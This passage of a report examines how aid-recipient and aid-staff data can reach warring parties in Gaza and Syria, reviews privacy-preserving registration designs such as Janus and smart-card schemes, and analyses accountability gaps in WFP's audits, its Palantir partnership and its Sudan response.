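In 2025, Israel introduced registration rules that require international aid groups in Gaza and the West Bank to submit lists of their staff, including names, passport numbers and identity numbers, according to The National's *Israeli court grants 'temporary injunction' to delay West Bank and Gaza ban* (2026). The rules cover staff rather than aid recipients, although some local staff may also receive aid.

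Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Israel planned to bar 37 organisations on 1 March for refusing to provide the lists. They included Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), Oxfam, CARE and the Norwegian Refugee Council. After several of them went to court, a judge froze the order on 27 February. AIDA, an umbrella body for aid groups, had joined the petition to argue about Israel's duties as an occupying power, and complained that the court had then confined the hearing to data privacy. According to AIDA (2026), the state had also confirmed that it wanted extensive personal data on all staff in Gaza and the West Bank.

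The Supreme Court rejected the petitions on 19 May 2026. Al Arabiya's *Israel says top court upholds aid groups Gaza ban* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the state may demand "identifying information on employees" as a condition of registration. The groups had 30 days to comply or stop work.

COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry body responsible for civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, said that Israel's rules for vetting aid groups would keep Hamas from infiltrating them. JNS's *High Court rejects challenge to Israel's aid organization vetting system* mentions Fadi al-Wadiya, an MSF employee whom Israel's army accused of being a rocket specialist for Palestinian Islamic Jihad. MSF confirmed that it had employed him but denied that he was a terrorist. An armed group could place a member in an aid organisation, and governments screen people in sensitive jobs.

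Aid groups replied that handing over the lists would endanger their staff, and Al Arabiya reports that 15 MSF employees have been killed in Gaza since the war began. The groups also feared that employees could sue them under European privacy law. According to Hasson (2026) in *High Court upholds rules requiring Gaza, West Bank aid groups to hand*, the court answered that this law allows transfers for security reasons in some circumstances. The petitioners had proposed other ways to vet staff, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Humanitarian organisations petition Israeli High Court as closure deadline approaches* (2026).

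The rules cover more than security, which weakens the security argument for them. Hasson explains that the committee in charge can also refuse a group if it or its staff have published calls to boycott Israel in the past seven years. A list of names would let officials search for such calls. The Diaspora Affairs Ministry leads the committee, which includes the Defence Ministry and other security bodies, so a list submitted for registration reaches the institutions fighting the war.

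JNS reports that, by the time of the ruling, the authorities had approved 30 applications, denied 19 and were reviewing 47. Groups must submit staff details to be approved, so Israel has presumably obtained the lists of those 30 groups and used them for screening. No public report connects an arrest or attack to a submitted list. The deaths of MSF's employees are not evidence either way, because MSF decided not to share its list.

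An agency deciding whether to refuse has to weigh a possible danger to its staff against a certain loss of supplies for the people who depend on aid. Unregistered groups cannot bring in supplies or foreign staff, and Hasson reports that they have had to buy goods inside Gaza at soaring prices. The *Joint statement on humanitarian access in Gaza and the registration law* (2026), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry in June, urged Israel not to implement the law in its current form. In November, al-Rozzi was still asking in *Israel Continues to Dismantle the Humanitarian System That Keeps Gaza Alive* (2026) whether the aid system could keep working under the restrictions.

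### Cameras at food sites in Gaza

A warring party can also collect data while people queue for food, without seeing an agency's database. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation backed by the United States and Israel, ran food sites in Gaza from May to November 2025. AP reported in July that, according to an American contractor who had worked there, some of the cameras had facial recognition software, and American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the footage together in a control room. The contractor said that if the software recognised a person of interest, a name and age appeared on the screen.

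AP saw live footage with some streams labelled "analytics". The contractor said these were the ones using facial recognition, but did not know where the software's reference photographs came from. Safe Reach Solutions, which handled the sites' logistics, denied gathering intelligence. Israel's army said it had not developed or operated security screening systems inside the sites.

If the contractor is right, a warring party obtained and used data on people collecting food. One person's account and a label on a screen make this credible but do not prove it. AP did not trace any arrest or killing to a match.

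A system like this would also make many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software compares each face with a watchlist of 5,000. That makes 50 million comparisons, so a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 50 false alerts. If five people on the list came for food and the software identified four of them, only four of the 54 alerts would be correct. Soldiers could check the alerts against other evidence, but a man who came for food and happened to resemble someone on the list would not know that he needed to clear his name.

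Even thousands of deaths at these sites would not show that the military was using recipients' data to choose whom to kill, because firing at a crowd requires no names or faces. Lawyers for the aid groups told Hasson that the scheme had ended with 2,600 people killed. Israeli soldiers told Haaretz in June 2025 that commanders had ordered troops to fire at crowds near the sites to drive them away. Israel's leaders denied this.

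### Hospital coordinates in Syria

Aid groups sometimes give location data to warring parties on purpose. During Syria's civil war, OCHA ran a notification system through which hospitals and other humanitarian sites could submit their coordinates. OCHA passed the coordinates to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition so that their forces could avoid the sites. Russia was bombing opposition areas at the time in support of the Syrian government.

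The New York Times compiled a list of 182 notified sites in December 2019 and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, or 15%, since April. Some medical workers concluded that the notifications were helping pilots find hospitals.

In 2019, the UN Secretary-General set up an inquiry that examined a small number of attacks in north-western Syria. Its summary, released in April 2020, found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several of them. The summary did not name Russia or establish that the attackers had used the submitted coordinates to choose their targets.

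Commanders may have used the list to find the hospitals they attacked, or they may have found them without it. Large buildings with ambulances outside are hard to hide, and the Syrian government knew where many of the hospitals were because it had once run them. Some of the submitted coordinates were wrong, and a strike on a hospital a kilometre from its listed position would suggest that the attackers had another source of information.

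Investigators could test these explanations by comparing notified hospitals with similar ones that had stayed off the list. If attacks damaged 15% of both groups, the list failed to protect hospitals but probably did not guide the bombing. If attacks damaged 30% of notified hospitals and 10% of the others, the suspicion that the list guided them would be much stronger. It would still not be proved, because hospitals in the most dangerous places may have been the most eager to notify. A jump in attacks on the same hospital soon after it submitted its coordinates would be harder to explain by location.

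### Links to military target selection

None of these cases shows an aid register feeding a military targeting system. Syria comes closest, because attackers hit places whose coordinates were held by a force allied with them, but the record doesn't show that the list was used to choose targets. Such use is documented in Afghanistan, but with government employment records. The claim that recipients' data was used for targeting in Gaza is inferred from three facts: somebody broke into WFP's register, Israel's army uses data analysis to select targets, and the exposed fields would help find people.

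In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published the best-known account of that analysis. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that a machine-learning system called Lavender had rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. According to the article, the ratings were based on mass surveillance. It did not mention aid records, but this is weak evidence that the army did not use them, because the officers described only some of the inputs.

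The inference is technically reasonable. If an army has intercepted calls from a phone but doesn't know whose it is, a ration record could link the number to a name, an identity number and a neighbourhood. The army could then use the identity number to look up the owner's age and relatives in the population registry.

Aid data could also make a targeting model less accurate. The +972 article quotes a guide to such systems, written by the head of an Israeli signals intelligence unit, that lists frequent changes of phone and address among possible signs of militancy. Displaced families often change both. A register that recorded each move could make an ordinary family look suspicious to a model trained on data from a period when most people stayed at home. The same distribution shift affects hunger forecasts, but in targeting the error could get the family killed.

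A targeting file might be evidence that aid data reached a military if it contains a detail found only in the aid agency's records, such as a misspelled name or a registration number. Courts or defecting officials might eventually release such a file, but people outside the military are unlikely to see one while the war continues.

Agencies could check whether their data has leaked by adding invented records to their databases, as security teams sometimes do, each with a working phone number used nowhere else. If anyone calls one of those numbers, someone has probably copied the database, and the caller's approach may show whether the aim is fraud or surveillance. In a war zone, the invented records must not contain real addresses, because an army that took a record as genuine might attack whoever lived there.

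## Security research on registration systems that hold less data

An agency that plants invented records in its database can detect that somebody has copied it, but only after the fact. Holding no data worth copying would be safer, but an agency needs some records to tell whether a family has already registered or collected this month's food. Since 2023, cryptographers working with the ICRC have published designs meant to prevent double claims without creating a database worth stealing.

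Designs for registration systems that hold less data start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may be able to do. In armed conflict, a warring party may seize the laptop at a registration desk, hack a server, or force staff to hand over passwords and run searches. *A Privacy-Preserving Aid Distribution System with Assessment Capabilities* (Knabenhans, 2025) describes adversaries ranging from corrupt officials to armed groups.

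Soldiers who take over a working registration desk can force staff to use whatever access they have, though not to reveal data they never held. Encryption alone is therefore not enough, and the agency also needs a way to disable the desk remotely.

### One family's card, from registration to audit

Paper lists are not a safe alternative, because anyone who takes one gets every name on it. *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving families smart cards, which are cheap, tamper-resistant computers. Suppose a family in Dorrin is entitled to five bags of rice a month.

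A mother goes to the registration desk, where staff confirm with village elders that her family qualifies. They load a card with the entitlement and a random number that they can later use to cancel the card. The card generates a secret key, and staff copy the card for her daughter without seeing the key. Staff keep a file linking the family to its cancellation number, but they will not learn when the family collects food.

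In June the mother puts her card into a reader at the distribution point. The reader sends the card the number of the month and a list of cancelled numbers. If hers is not on the list, and the card has not already answered for that month or a later one, it computes a tag:

tag = F(k, month)

Here k is the family's secret key and F is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The card also gives the entitlement and a signature that shows it is genuine. If the daughter comes later in June with the second card, it will produce the same tag, so staff will know the family has already collected. In July the tag will be different, and nobody at the counter can link it to the one from June.

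For the audit, the card seals the number of bags in a commitment:

c = g^m · h^r

In the commitment g^m · h^r, m is the number of bags, r is a random number, and g and h are public constants. Without r, the commitment reveals nothing about m. But multiplying commitments adds the numbers of bags inside them, so if three families collect 5, 3 and 4 bags, the product is g^12 · h^(r₁+r₂+r₃). The distribution point gives the auditor the commitments, the total of 12 and the sum of the random numbers. The auditor checks the signatures, checks that no tag appears twice, and compares the total with the warehouse records. If 15 bags left the warehouse, three are unaccounted for.

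| Party | What it learns | What the system hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration desk | Who the family is and what it is entitled to | When and where it collects |
| Distribution point | The number of bags due and this month's tag | The family's name and its earlier collections |
| Auditor | Total bags and number of collections | How much any one family received |

### What the proofs cover

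Wang and colleagues prove that a dishonest distribution point cannot use the messages from two families' cards to tell the families apart, provided that the outputs of F look random. They also prove that the distribution point cannot justify to an auditor more aid than genuine cards requested. This second result assumes that nobody can forge a signature or solve the discrete logarithm problem, a calculation that cryptographers believe is infeasible with conventional computers at the sizes used in cryptography.

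The card version also depends on nobody being able to read or alter a card's contents. Every card holds the same signing key, so an attacker who extracted it from one card could create any number of fake families.

The privacy proof has exceptions that could matter in a small town. It compares only families with the same entitlement. If just one family receives nine bags, staff can recognise its visits every month without knowing its name. The proof also excludes cases where only one of the two families is on the cancellation list. A warring party that held both the desk's file and a distribution point could put one family's number on a false cancellation list and identify the family when its card is rejected. Staff may also recognise people by sight, which cryptography cannot prevent.

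Speed is unlikely to be a problem while the list of cancelled families is short. On a commercial smart card, registration took less than a tenth of a second. Collection took less than five seconds with 512 cancelled families on the list, including 3.3 seconds to handle the list. The handling time grows in proportion to the list, so 5,000 cancellations would take more than 30 seconds per visit. In a war, cancellations could build up quickly because the agency has to cancel and replace cards when families change.

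A smartphone version needs more demanding cryptography because owners can alter the software on their phones. This version still finished within seconds when 1,024 families had been cancelled. Neither version needs the internet. If families can choose between several distribution points, staff have to exchange lists of used tags, but they can do this with a USB stick.

*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to budgets that households spend at local shops. The cards update an encrypted store of balances, and a shopkeeper learns only whether the customer is registered and has enough money left. A dishonest shopkeeper could restore an old copy of the store to try to tell customers apart. The cards can detect this, which deters shopkeepers who fear getting caught but does not make the attack impossible.

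### Janus returns only yes or no

The cards stop a registered family from collecting twice, but a family could still register twice under different names. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses biometrics to prevent this. Staff at the registration desk scan a newcomer's fingers or irises, and the desk's computer works with another, such as one at ICRC headquarters in Geneva, to search for a match. The search shows staff only whether the person is already in the database, and the desk's computer then deletes the scan.

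The researchers built three variants.

**Secure two-party computation** splits each biometric template into two random-looking shares. If the template is 1011, the registration desk might hold the random string 0110 and headquarters 1101. Either string alone reveals nothing about the template, but adding them bit by bit without carrying gives 1011. The computers at the two sites compare a newcomer's template with every stored one without showing each other their shares.

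**Encrypted matching** stores encrypted templates at the desk and the decryption key at headquarters. The desk's computer calculates the distance between the new scan and each template without decrypting anything, then masks the results with random numbers. Headquarters decrypts the masked results, and the two computers jointly check whether any distance is below the match threshold.

**Trusted hardware** keeps the templates in a sealed area of the desk computer's processor. Headquarters has to approve each search with a digital signature, but does not see the scan.

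| Variant | People in the database | Two irises | Four fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party computation | 1,000 | 39 seconds, 0.93 GiB | 52 seconds, 2.36 GiB |
| Encrypted matching | About 8,000 | 40 seconds, 56 MiB | 4.4 seconds, 155 MiB |
| Trusted hardware | About 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds, under 1 KiB | Under 0.05 seconds, under 1 KiB |

The times are for computation on one core of a laptop processor, and the data volumes are what the two computers exchange for each newcomer. Over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, sending 155 MiB would add more than two minutes, so irises could be faster than fingerprints in practice, despite the longer computation.

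EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend encrypted matching for large programmes and two-party computation for small ones. Trusted hardware is by far the fastest, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, and the agency has to trust the manufacturer.

A typical ICRC programme has 1,000 to 10,000 recipients, far fewer than the 9 million people WFP wanted to register in northern Yemen. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes private iris checks for millions of users, but the fast version needs three parties with eight data-centre GPUs each. Janus is designed for commodity computers and a limited connection.

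### Encryption does not correct a bad match

Janus needs more than one scan per person because the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, a new person checked against a database of 10,000 people has a 63% chance of a false match. Requiring four fingers to match, each with a false match rate of 1%, reduces that risk to about one in 10,000. Requiring two irises to match, each with a false match rate of 0.01%, reduces it by the same amount.

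The drawback is that more double registrations go undetected, because a repeat registrant is missed if any one finger fails to match. With a failure rate of 3% per finger, up to 12% of repeat registrants would be missed. This calculation assumes that errors on different fingers are independent, which may not hold for labourers whose prints are all worn.

The researchers expect encryption itself to have little effect on accuracy, because the software performs nearly the same comparison as it would on unencrypted data. They tested Janus's speed with random data rather than real biometrics and did not measure its error rates.

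A yes-or-no answer also makes errors harder to correct. Staff cannot compare the newcomer's details with the matching record, because nobody can see which record it is. They can still ask community representatives about her while she is at the desk, and Janus does not prevent them from registering her despite the match.

### If soldiers capture the desk

Janus offers strong protection against theft. With two-party computation or encrypted matching, someone who copies the files at one end gets nothing readable. The two computers can also regularly refresh their shares or keys, so files stolen from the desk in March are useless when combined with files stolen from headquarters in June.

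A captured registration desk is more dangerous because it can still run searches. Soldiers could scan a detainee's irises to find out whether he had registered for aid. Koltermann (2024) explains in *JANUS* that someone in Geneva can stop the searches by shutting down the system. But that person has to know about the capture, and the intruders who broke into the ICRC's servers in 2021 went undetected for weeks.

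The safety argument also assumes that both computers follow the agreed steps and that their operators do not pool what they know. The first assumption would fail if captors rewrote the desk's software. The second depends on two offices of the same organisation acting independently. The ICRC's legal protection against demands for its data helps, but many aid groups have no such protection.

### Comparing names between agencies

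People may also register with two agencies, and estimates of such duplicates run as high as 15%. To find them, some agencies exchange hashes, which are scrambled versions of names and other details. However, anyone with the hashes can scramble a list of likely names and look for matches, and one spelling difference can hide a real duplicate.

*xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) avoids biometrics by turning each person's biographical details into a 511-bit string, so that similar records give similar strings. Two agencies' headquarters hold random-looking shares of the strings and flag a pair of records as a possible duplicate if their strings differ in at most 132 bits. The threat model assumes that an armed group may coerce a field team, and the design aims to stop that team from reading other agencies' records.

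The system found 99.4% of duplicates in a synthetic database of about 131,000 records, and wrongly flagged about one newcomer in 1,000. If 300 of 2,000 newcomers were duplicates, it would find about 298 and wrongly flag about two other people. Processing took three hours at the researchers' target size, compared with about ten days for an existing method. The system may do less well on real records, for instance where many people in a village share a name and have only estimated birth dates.

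A committee from the agencies then compares the full records of each flagged pair by hand. This gives people the review that Janus makes difficult, but it also reveals their data to more staff. A coerced team could also find out who is on the other lists by submitting one invented registration after another. Rausch and colleagues say agencies can only limit how fast this happens.

### Corrupt clerks, stolen cards and armed men

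All these designs rely on honest registration. A corrupt clerk could give genuine cards to invented families, and Wang and colleagues' audit would not detect this, because it checks only that the food went to registered cards. Registration staff also learn who the families are, so a ministry could demand their records. Encrypting UNHCR's copy of the Rohingya records would not have kept the data from Bangladesh's government, which had helped collect it.

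Families can hold several cards in case they lose one. If someone steals a card and uses it first, the family's other cards will produce a tag that staff have already seen, and the family will get nothing that month. A fingerprint check on the card would make theft less useful without requiring a central database, but it would not show whether an armed man has forced the person to collect aid. Carmela Troncoso, who worked on both the card system and Janus, cautioned in an interview with Swissinfo that some risk will always remain.

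### What prediction loses

These designs would have little effect on forecasts of hunger by district, which use prices, rainfall and counts of displaced people rather than names. They would have more effect on models that select households, such as the Lebanese formula, which scored every refugee family from its registration record. An agency could instead calculate the score at the registration desk, put the resulting entitlement on the card and delete the answers. But if it later changed the formula, or shelling destroyed a family's shop, it would have no record to update and would have to interview people again.

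Training a model is less of a problem, because a survey of a few thousand families can provide enough data, as it did in Lebanon. Checking who is missing out on aid is harder. If widows stopped collecting food in June, staff at the distribution point would see fewer tags but would not know whose were missing.

In *Humanitarian Aid Distribution with Privacy-Preserving Assessment Capabilities*, Knabenhans, Qin and colleagues (2026) note that earlier private systems are designed to prevent agencies from collecting such metrics. Their framework adds aggregate statistics, such as the share of aid that goes to a minority, without exposing individual recipients.

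Even totals can reveal one family's data. If one calculation counts the bags collected by 1,000 families and another leaves out one of them, the difference is that family's ration. In slides on the project, Knabenhans proposes encryption that allows the calculation to run only once. This suits a fixed monthly report better than model development, in which analysts usually run many calculations on the same records.

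### No reported field pilot

The papers on the card system and Janus report laboratory tests but no field pilots. On the code page for SPRING Lab's *Janus*, the developers warn that the software is an academic prototype unsuitable for production. In EPFL's *Safe Aid*, Justinas Sukaitis, an ICRC adviser who helped design both systems, said the card system still needed a feasibility study. According to Koltermann, a prototype combining the two was still only an idea in October 2024. An agency may have tested one of these systems since then without announcing it, especially in a war zone.

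## Audits and legal analyses of who answers for errors

In Dorrin, the family with four children and a mud-walled house scored $1.10 on the proxy means test, above the $1.00 cut-off, because the formula did not account for the shop they had lost to shelling. If they now live on $0.60 each a day, they were wrongly excluded. Six parties contributed to their exclusion. A university team set the formula's weights, and a software company runs the database that applies them. A UN agency chose the cut-off, and its local partner filled in the form. The authority that controls the town approved the criteria, and a foreign government paid for the programme's 5,000 places.

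| Party | What it could explain | What it could correct | Whether the family could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Why four children and mud walls give $1.10 | The formula, for the next round | In principle, but it made no decision about this family |
| Vendor | Which record and which version of the formula the software used | Software faults | In principle, but the agency holds much of the evidence |
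| UN agency | Why it chose the formula and the cut-off | The decision itself | No, unless the agency waives its immunity |
| Local partner | What its staff asked and wrote down | Mistakes on the form | In local courts, if they still work |
| Host authority | Why it approved the criteria | The criteria, and sometimes the list | In its own courts, during a war |
| Donor | Why it paid for 5,000 places | The number of places | Very unlikely; US law, for example, bars negligence claims against the government that arise abroad |

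An accountability gap exists when an error harms someone and nobody has to explain it, correct it or compensate the person. In humanitarian targeting, each party can defend its own part in an error. The formula may work well on average, the software may have applied it correctly, and the form may have been accurate when it was filled in. A partner organization's clerk may know that a family's shop has since burnt down but have no power to change the family's score, while the official who has that power has never been to the area.

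The agency is best placed to fix the error, by letting a supervisor overrule the score. But the programme is full, so the agency can add this family only by removing another or finding more food. It could hold back 250 places for appeals, but up to 250 other families would then have to wait while it hears the appeals.

### Why the family cannot take a UN agency to court

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. A 1947 convention gives similar protection to specialised agencies such as FAO. On its *Audit Reports* page, WFP invokes both conventions and warns that publishing an audit waives none of its immunities. It also says it lacks the resources to answer individual questions about the reports. If a family's exclusion matched an auditor's finding, the finding would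 therefore not help them get a hearing.

The 1946 convention also requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, such as those over contracts. This works reasonably well for suppliers whose contracts provide for arbitration, but not for a family left off a food list, which has no such contract.

The requirement can give people outside the organisation little protection, as happened in Haiti. UN peacekeepers brought cholera there in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and in 2016 an American appeals court ruled that the UN kept its immunity even if it had failed to offer another remedy. The European Court of Human Rights had taken a similar view in 2013, in a case about the Srebrenica massacre.

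The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data an organisation holds on them, correct mistakes and ask for human review of some fully automated decisions. WFP has its headquarters in Rome, but European regulators accept that the GDPR does not override the immunities of international organisations, so they can't order WFP to show people their data.

The GDPR binds European charities and companies, even when they handle data about people abroad. If a French charity had run the Dorrin programme from Paris, the family could have complained to the French regulator, provided they knew of it. A European charity that passes its lists to a UN agency must also meet the GDPR's conditions for international transfers, which gives it some leverage over what the agency does with the data.

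The EU's AI Act would help the family even less, because it protects affected people only if they are in the EU. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and it gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. A charity based in Paris might have duties under the Act for a machine-learning model that ranked families in Dorrin, but the families would probably have no right to an explanation. A simple formula may not count as AI under the Act.

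### What immunity protects

Immunity also protects the people in the database. The 1946 convention makes UN archives inviolable wherever they are, so a government has no legal right to search a UN office for a register of aid recipients. The aid groups that lost their challenge to Israel's demand for staff lists lacked this protection.

If local courts could hear claims against the World Food Programme (WFP), a warring party could use a lawsuit to demand the full list of aid recipients. It could also seize a warehouse to enforce a judgment, and any compensation might reduce the food available to other families.

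This protection did not stop the Houthis from detaining WFP staff, and it cannot prevent hacking. Records lose much of their protection when an agency collects them jointly with a government, as UNHCR did in Bangladesh.

There is a strong case for immunity when the alternative is a court controlled by a warring party, but that case is a much weaker reason to deny a family any independent appeal. An agency could keep its immunity and still let a panel outside the programme examine a file, require an explanation and order the agency to provide a ration. The panel would need to see only the disputed record, and no government would need access to any records.

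### Complaint lines, investigators and auditors

A family with no court or independent panel to turn to depends on the agency's own complaint system. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026), which covers audits completed in 2025, confirmed that several countries had basic complaint and feedback systems. Lebanon's system was relatively strong, and offices in Sudan and Yemen kept several channels open despite the fighting.

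But the auditors consistently found that staff implemented these systems weakly and made little use of the feedback people gave. Large backlogs, poor records and confusion over who was responsible for a case were common, particularly in Sudan, Yemen, Haiti, Mozambique, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Offices also kept limited records of the risk of wrongly including or excluding people.

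The report doesn't include how many excluded families complained, how many of them then got onto a list, or how long that took. A high success rate among resolved complaints could also be misleading. For example, a programme might wrongly leave out 1,000 families. If 400 of them complain, staff resolve 200 of the complaints, and 100 families get food, a manager could truthfully report that half of the resolved complaints succeeded, although 90% of the errors remain.

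Staff can also close a case without reconsidering the decision, as WFP's hotline operators in Yemen did. An accurate explanation of the criteria would not help the family in Dorrin.

WFP also has investigators, but they look for misconduct, and an honest clerk who uses a bad formula has committed none. They received 2,010 allegations in 2025, 63% of them about fraud or corruption. They took an average of 3.4 months to close a case or refer it elsewhere at the first stage, and full investigations took 15.8 months.

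Auditors can find faults in a whole system, but they don't decide individual cases, and managers can be slow to act on their findings. At the end of 2025, 181 of WFP's 483 open audit actions were past their deadlines, compared with 129 of 434 a year earlier. Budget cuts have also lengthened the wait between audits, to an estimated 3.1 years for high-risk operations and 13.7 years for low-risk ones.

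### The same privacy finding, year after year

Auditors have repeatedly examined SCOPE, WFP's main database of recipients, so its history can help show whether audits lead to change. Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal* reports that auditors found in 2017 that SCOPE needed "major improvement" in governance and risk management. WFP promised to address the weaknesses and spend more on its systems (Dissent, 2018, in *IRIN*).

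By November 2020 the SCOPE database held 63.8 million identities, of which WFP was actively managing 20.2 million. WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021) again concluded that the system needed major improvement. Most country offices had finished their privacy impact assessments, which identify the risks of collecting personal data, only after starting to use SCOPE. The auditors said this confirmed earlier results.

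Goldberg and Loy report that auditors examined WFP's work in Palestine in 2022 and found that the agency had neither assessed nor reduced the risks of collecting personal data there, because it lacked the technical staff. The Gaza breach happened four years later and did not involve SCOPE. The audit does not show that a risk assessment would have prevented the breach.

According to the Inspector General's report, auditors were still asking for privacy risk assessments of SCOPE in 2025. They also reported that WFP's restructuring that year had removed its regional data protection leads, and that its central privacy office was short of resources and mostly reacted to problems. These findings suggest that audits identified the problem well but did little to make WFP solve it.

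When an assessment is completed after registration begins, recipients bear the risk in the meantime. An evaluation of WFP's digital technology as a whole, summarised by UNEG, a network of UN evaluation offices, similarly warned that WFP was in danger of shifting risks onto the people it serves without giving them a meaningful part in choosing the technology.

The 2021 audit is also relevant to wrongful exclusion because it found that errors in the records made it harder to enrol people in programmes. These errors arose because country offices had not always decided who should check and clean the records. Responsibility was also unclear at headquarters. The committee overseeing WFP's cash platform, which included SCOPE, finished its work in 2017, and by early 2020 SCOPE had no senior sponsor. WFP's technology division had ended up making policy decisions that programme managers would normally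 make.

In October 2020, 41% of registrations did not use the latest version of the mobile application. Earlier audit work in Somalia had linked old versions to fraud and mass manipulation of recipient data. During the pandemic, some country offices also relaxed controls such as fingerprint checks. This may have kept some families from being wrongly rejected, but headquarters knew little about the changes, and the auditors could not establish that the offices had considered other safeguards.

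More than 20 governments had asked WFP for SCOPE or similar technology by November 2020. The auditors found that projects in Iraq, Namibia and Nigeria lacked a clear division of responsibilities, a plan for handing over the systems, and critical elements of data protection. In a country at war, such a project could give a warring party a register of its own population.

The auditors found that SCOPE had better privacy and access controls than other platforms, and every country office they contacted saw benefits in using it. They did not recommend abandoning it. Even a badly governed central database may be safer than many separate spreadsheets, although a thief who breaks into it can take far more data.

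### DOTS and Palantir

WFP's disputed partnership with Palantir concerns another system, the Digital Operations and Transformation System (DOTS), which combines data from across WFP. DOTS runs on Palantir's Foundry software. Palantir also works for the US military and intelligence agencies. The partnership began with a pilot in 2017. When WFP announced a larger agreement in 2019, it argued that even small efficiencies would save a great deal because it buys 3 million tonnes of food a year.

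Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* reports that WFP said the pilot had already saved $30 million and that Palantir would not see data that could be linked to individuals. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019) warned that the deal could seriously undermine WFP's reputation and the rights of the people it serves.

Much of the argument since then has been about what data goes into DOTS. A logistics record might show that 312 rations reached distribution point 14 on 12 June. A recipient record might show that card 88213 collected one of them. The recipient record contains no name, but anyone who could also search the registration database could identify the cardholder.

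Jean-Martin Bauer, who heads WFP's food security analysis service, told a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security that "there's no beneficiary information transiting through" Palantir's software. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, quotes and disputes this statement. The letter cites research by the campaign group Tech for Bad that found WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the applications used with SCOPE for "data reconciliation".

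Both could be right, because "data reconciliation" can mean comparing totals, such as 312 rations delivered and 312 collected, or matching individual cards. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the recipient data in the system as aggregate, which would fit comparing totals. WFP could largely settle which method it uses by publishing a list of the data fields that enter DOTS and letting an outside auditor check it.

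Logistics data can also be dangerous in a war. A weekly delivery of 312 rations reveals roughly how many families are sheltering nearby and which road supplies them. The signatories argue that such information could help someone control civilians' access to food, though they acknowledge there is no proof this has happened.

In 2026 a leaked internal audit from August 2025 added to the dispute. According to the Global Digital Justice Forum's letter, the auditors rated failures in privacy and risk management "high priority". They found that WFP had not adequately addressed privacy concerns raised about DOTS inside and outside the agency and had no clearly defined exit strategy.

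WFP's Inspector General has published a milder summary of what is probably the same audit. It rates several data platforms, including DOTS, as "some improvement needed" overall. The auditors found clear ownership of most platforms but asked WFP to improve the governance of DOTS. Four of the 13 agreed actions were high priority. The two accounts are compatible, because one platform can have serious problems even if the overall rating for the group is moderate.

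The letter dates a five-year renewal of the contract to July 2026, but other accounts make that date doubtful. *Tell the UN World Food Programme drop Palantir* (2026), a petition, cites a France 24 and PassBlue investigation published on 7 August, which reported that the contract was close to completion and that the parties would sign it that month. On 10 August, *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) still described WFP as preparing to renew. By October, APC's *Drop Palantir* (2026) said that WFP had "reportedly" renewed.

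Without an exit strategy, WFP can't easily replace Palantir, so it has less power to demand explanations or changes. The signatories also complain that they can't see the contract. Freedom of information laws have exposed details of Palantir's deals with governments, but they don't apply to the UN. The signatories say a legal audit in 2020 reportedly flagged wording that let Palantir use data for "performance improvement", which might include improving its commercial products. Only the contract could show whether that wording is still there and what it permits.

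### When nobody acts on a correct warning

People can also go without food when the forecast is right and no formula has excluded them. In July 2024, WFP raised its monthly target in Sudan from 5 million people to 8.7 million in response to IPC projections and famine warnings. But it reached fewer than 2 million people a month from June to September, and about 3 million in the last quarter.

The shortfall was worst in the places with the most serious warnings. In 2024, WFP helped only 15%, or roughly 400,000, of the about 2.7 million people living in 27 places that analysts had classified as in famine or at risk of it. Some families in areas at risk of famine received aid only once or twice that year.

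Fighting and official obstruction explain much of this. The Adré crossing from Chad, a main route into Darfur, was closed for six months, and convoys struggled to cross the front lines. International law forbids warring parties from starving civilians, so a commander who deliberately blocks food could in principle face prosecution. No comparable rule holds agencies or donors accountable for responding slowly.

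WFP's auditors also found problems within the agency's control. In 2024 the Sudan office relied on one staff member, based in Nairobi, to manage access negotiations, down from three the year before. The office never set up a coordination group WFP's regional office had recommended in July 2023. Managers did not consistently analyse why deliveries fell short, and the meeting records auditors reviewed contained no plans to correct the problem.

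The audit does not estimate how many more people a better-run office would have reached. Deliveries rose after Adré reopened in August 2024, which suggests access was the main obstacle. But cash transfers also grew, from about $1 million a month to $10 million, and the auditors attribute this partly to pressure from donors and headquarters. They also blame poor planning and contracting delays for some of the slow start, so at least part of the delay was probably avoidable.

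The number of people WFP helped in Sudan later rose, to more than 4.7 million in May 2025. From March to June 2025 WFP also delivered a much higher share of its plans, more than 85%, but it had first cut those plans from 90% of the need identified by the IPC to 50%.

Anticipatory funds reduce this gap because their rules specify in advance who must pay. For other warnings, an agency could require a named official to reply in writing within ten days with either a plan or a reason for not acting. In Sudan, such replies would have helped auditors distinguish deliveries that the warring parties blocked from those nobody had organised.

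## Humanitarian oversight compared with general AI safety practice

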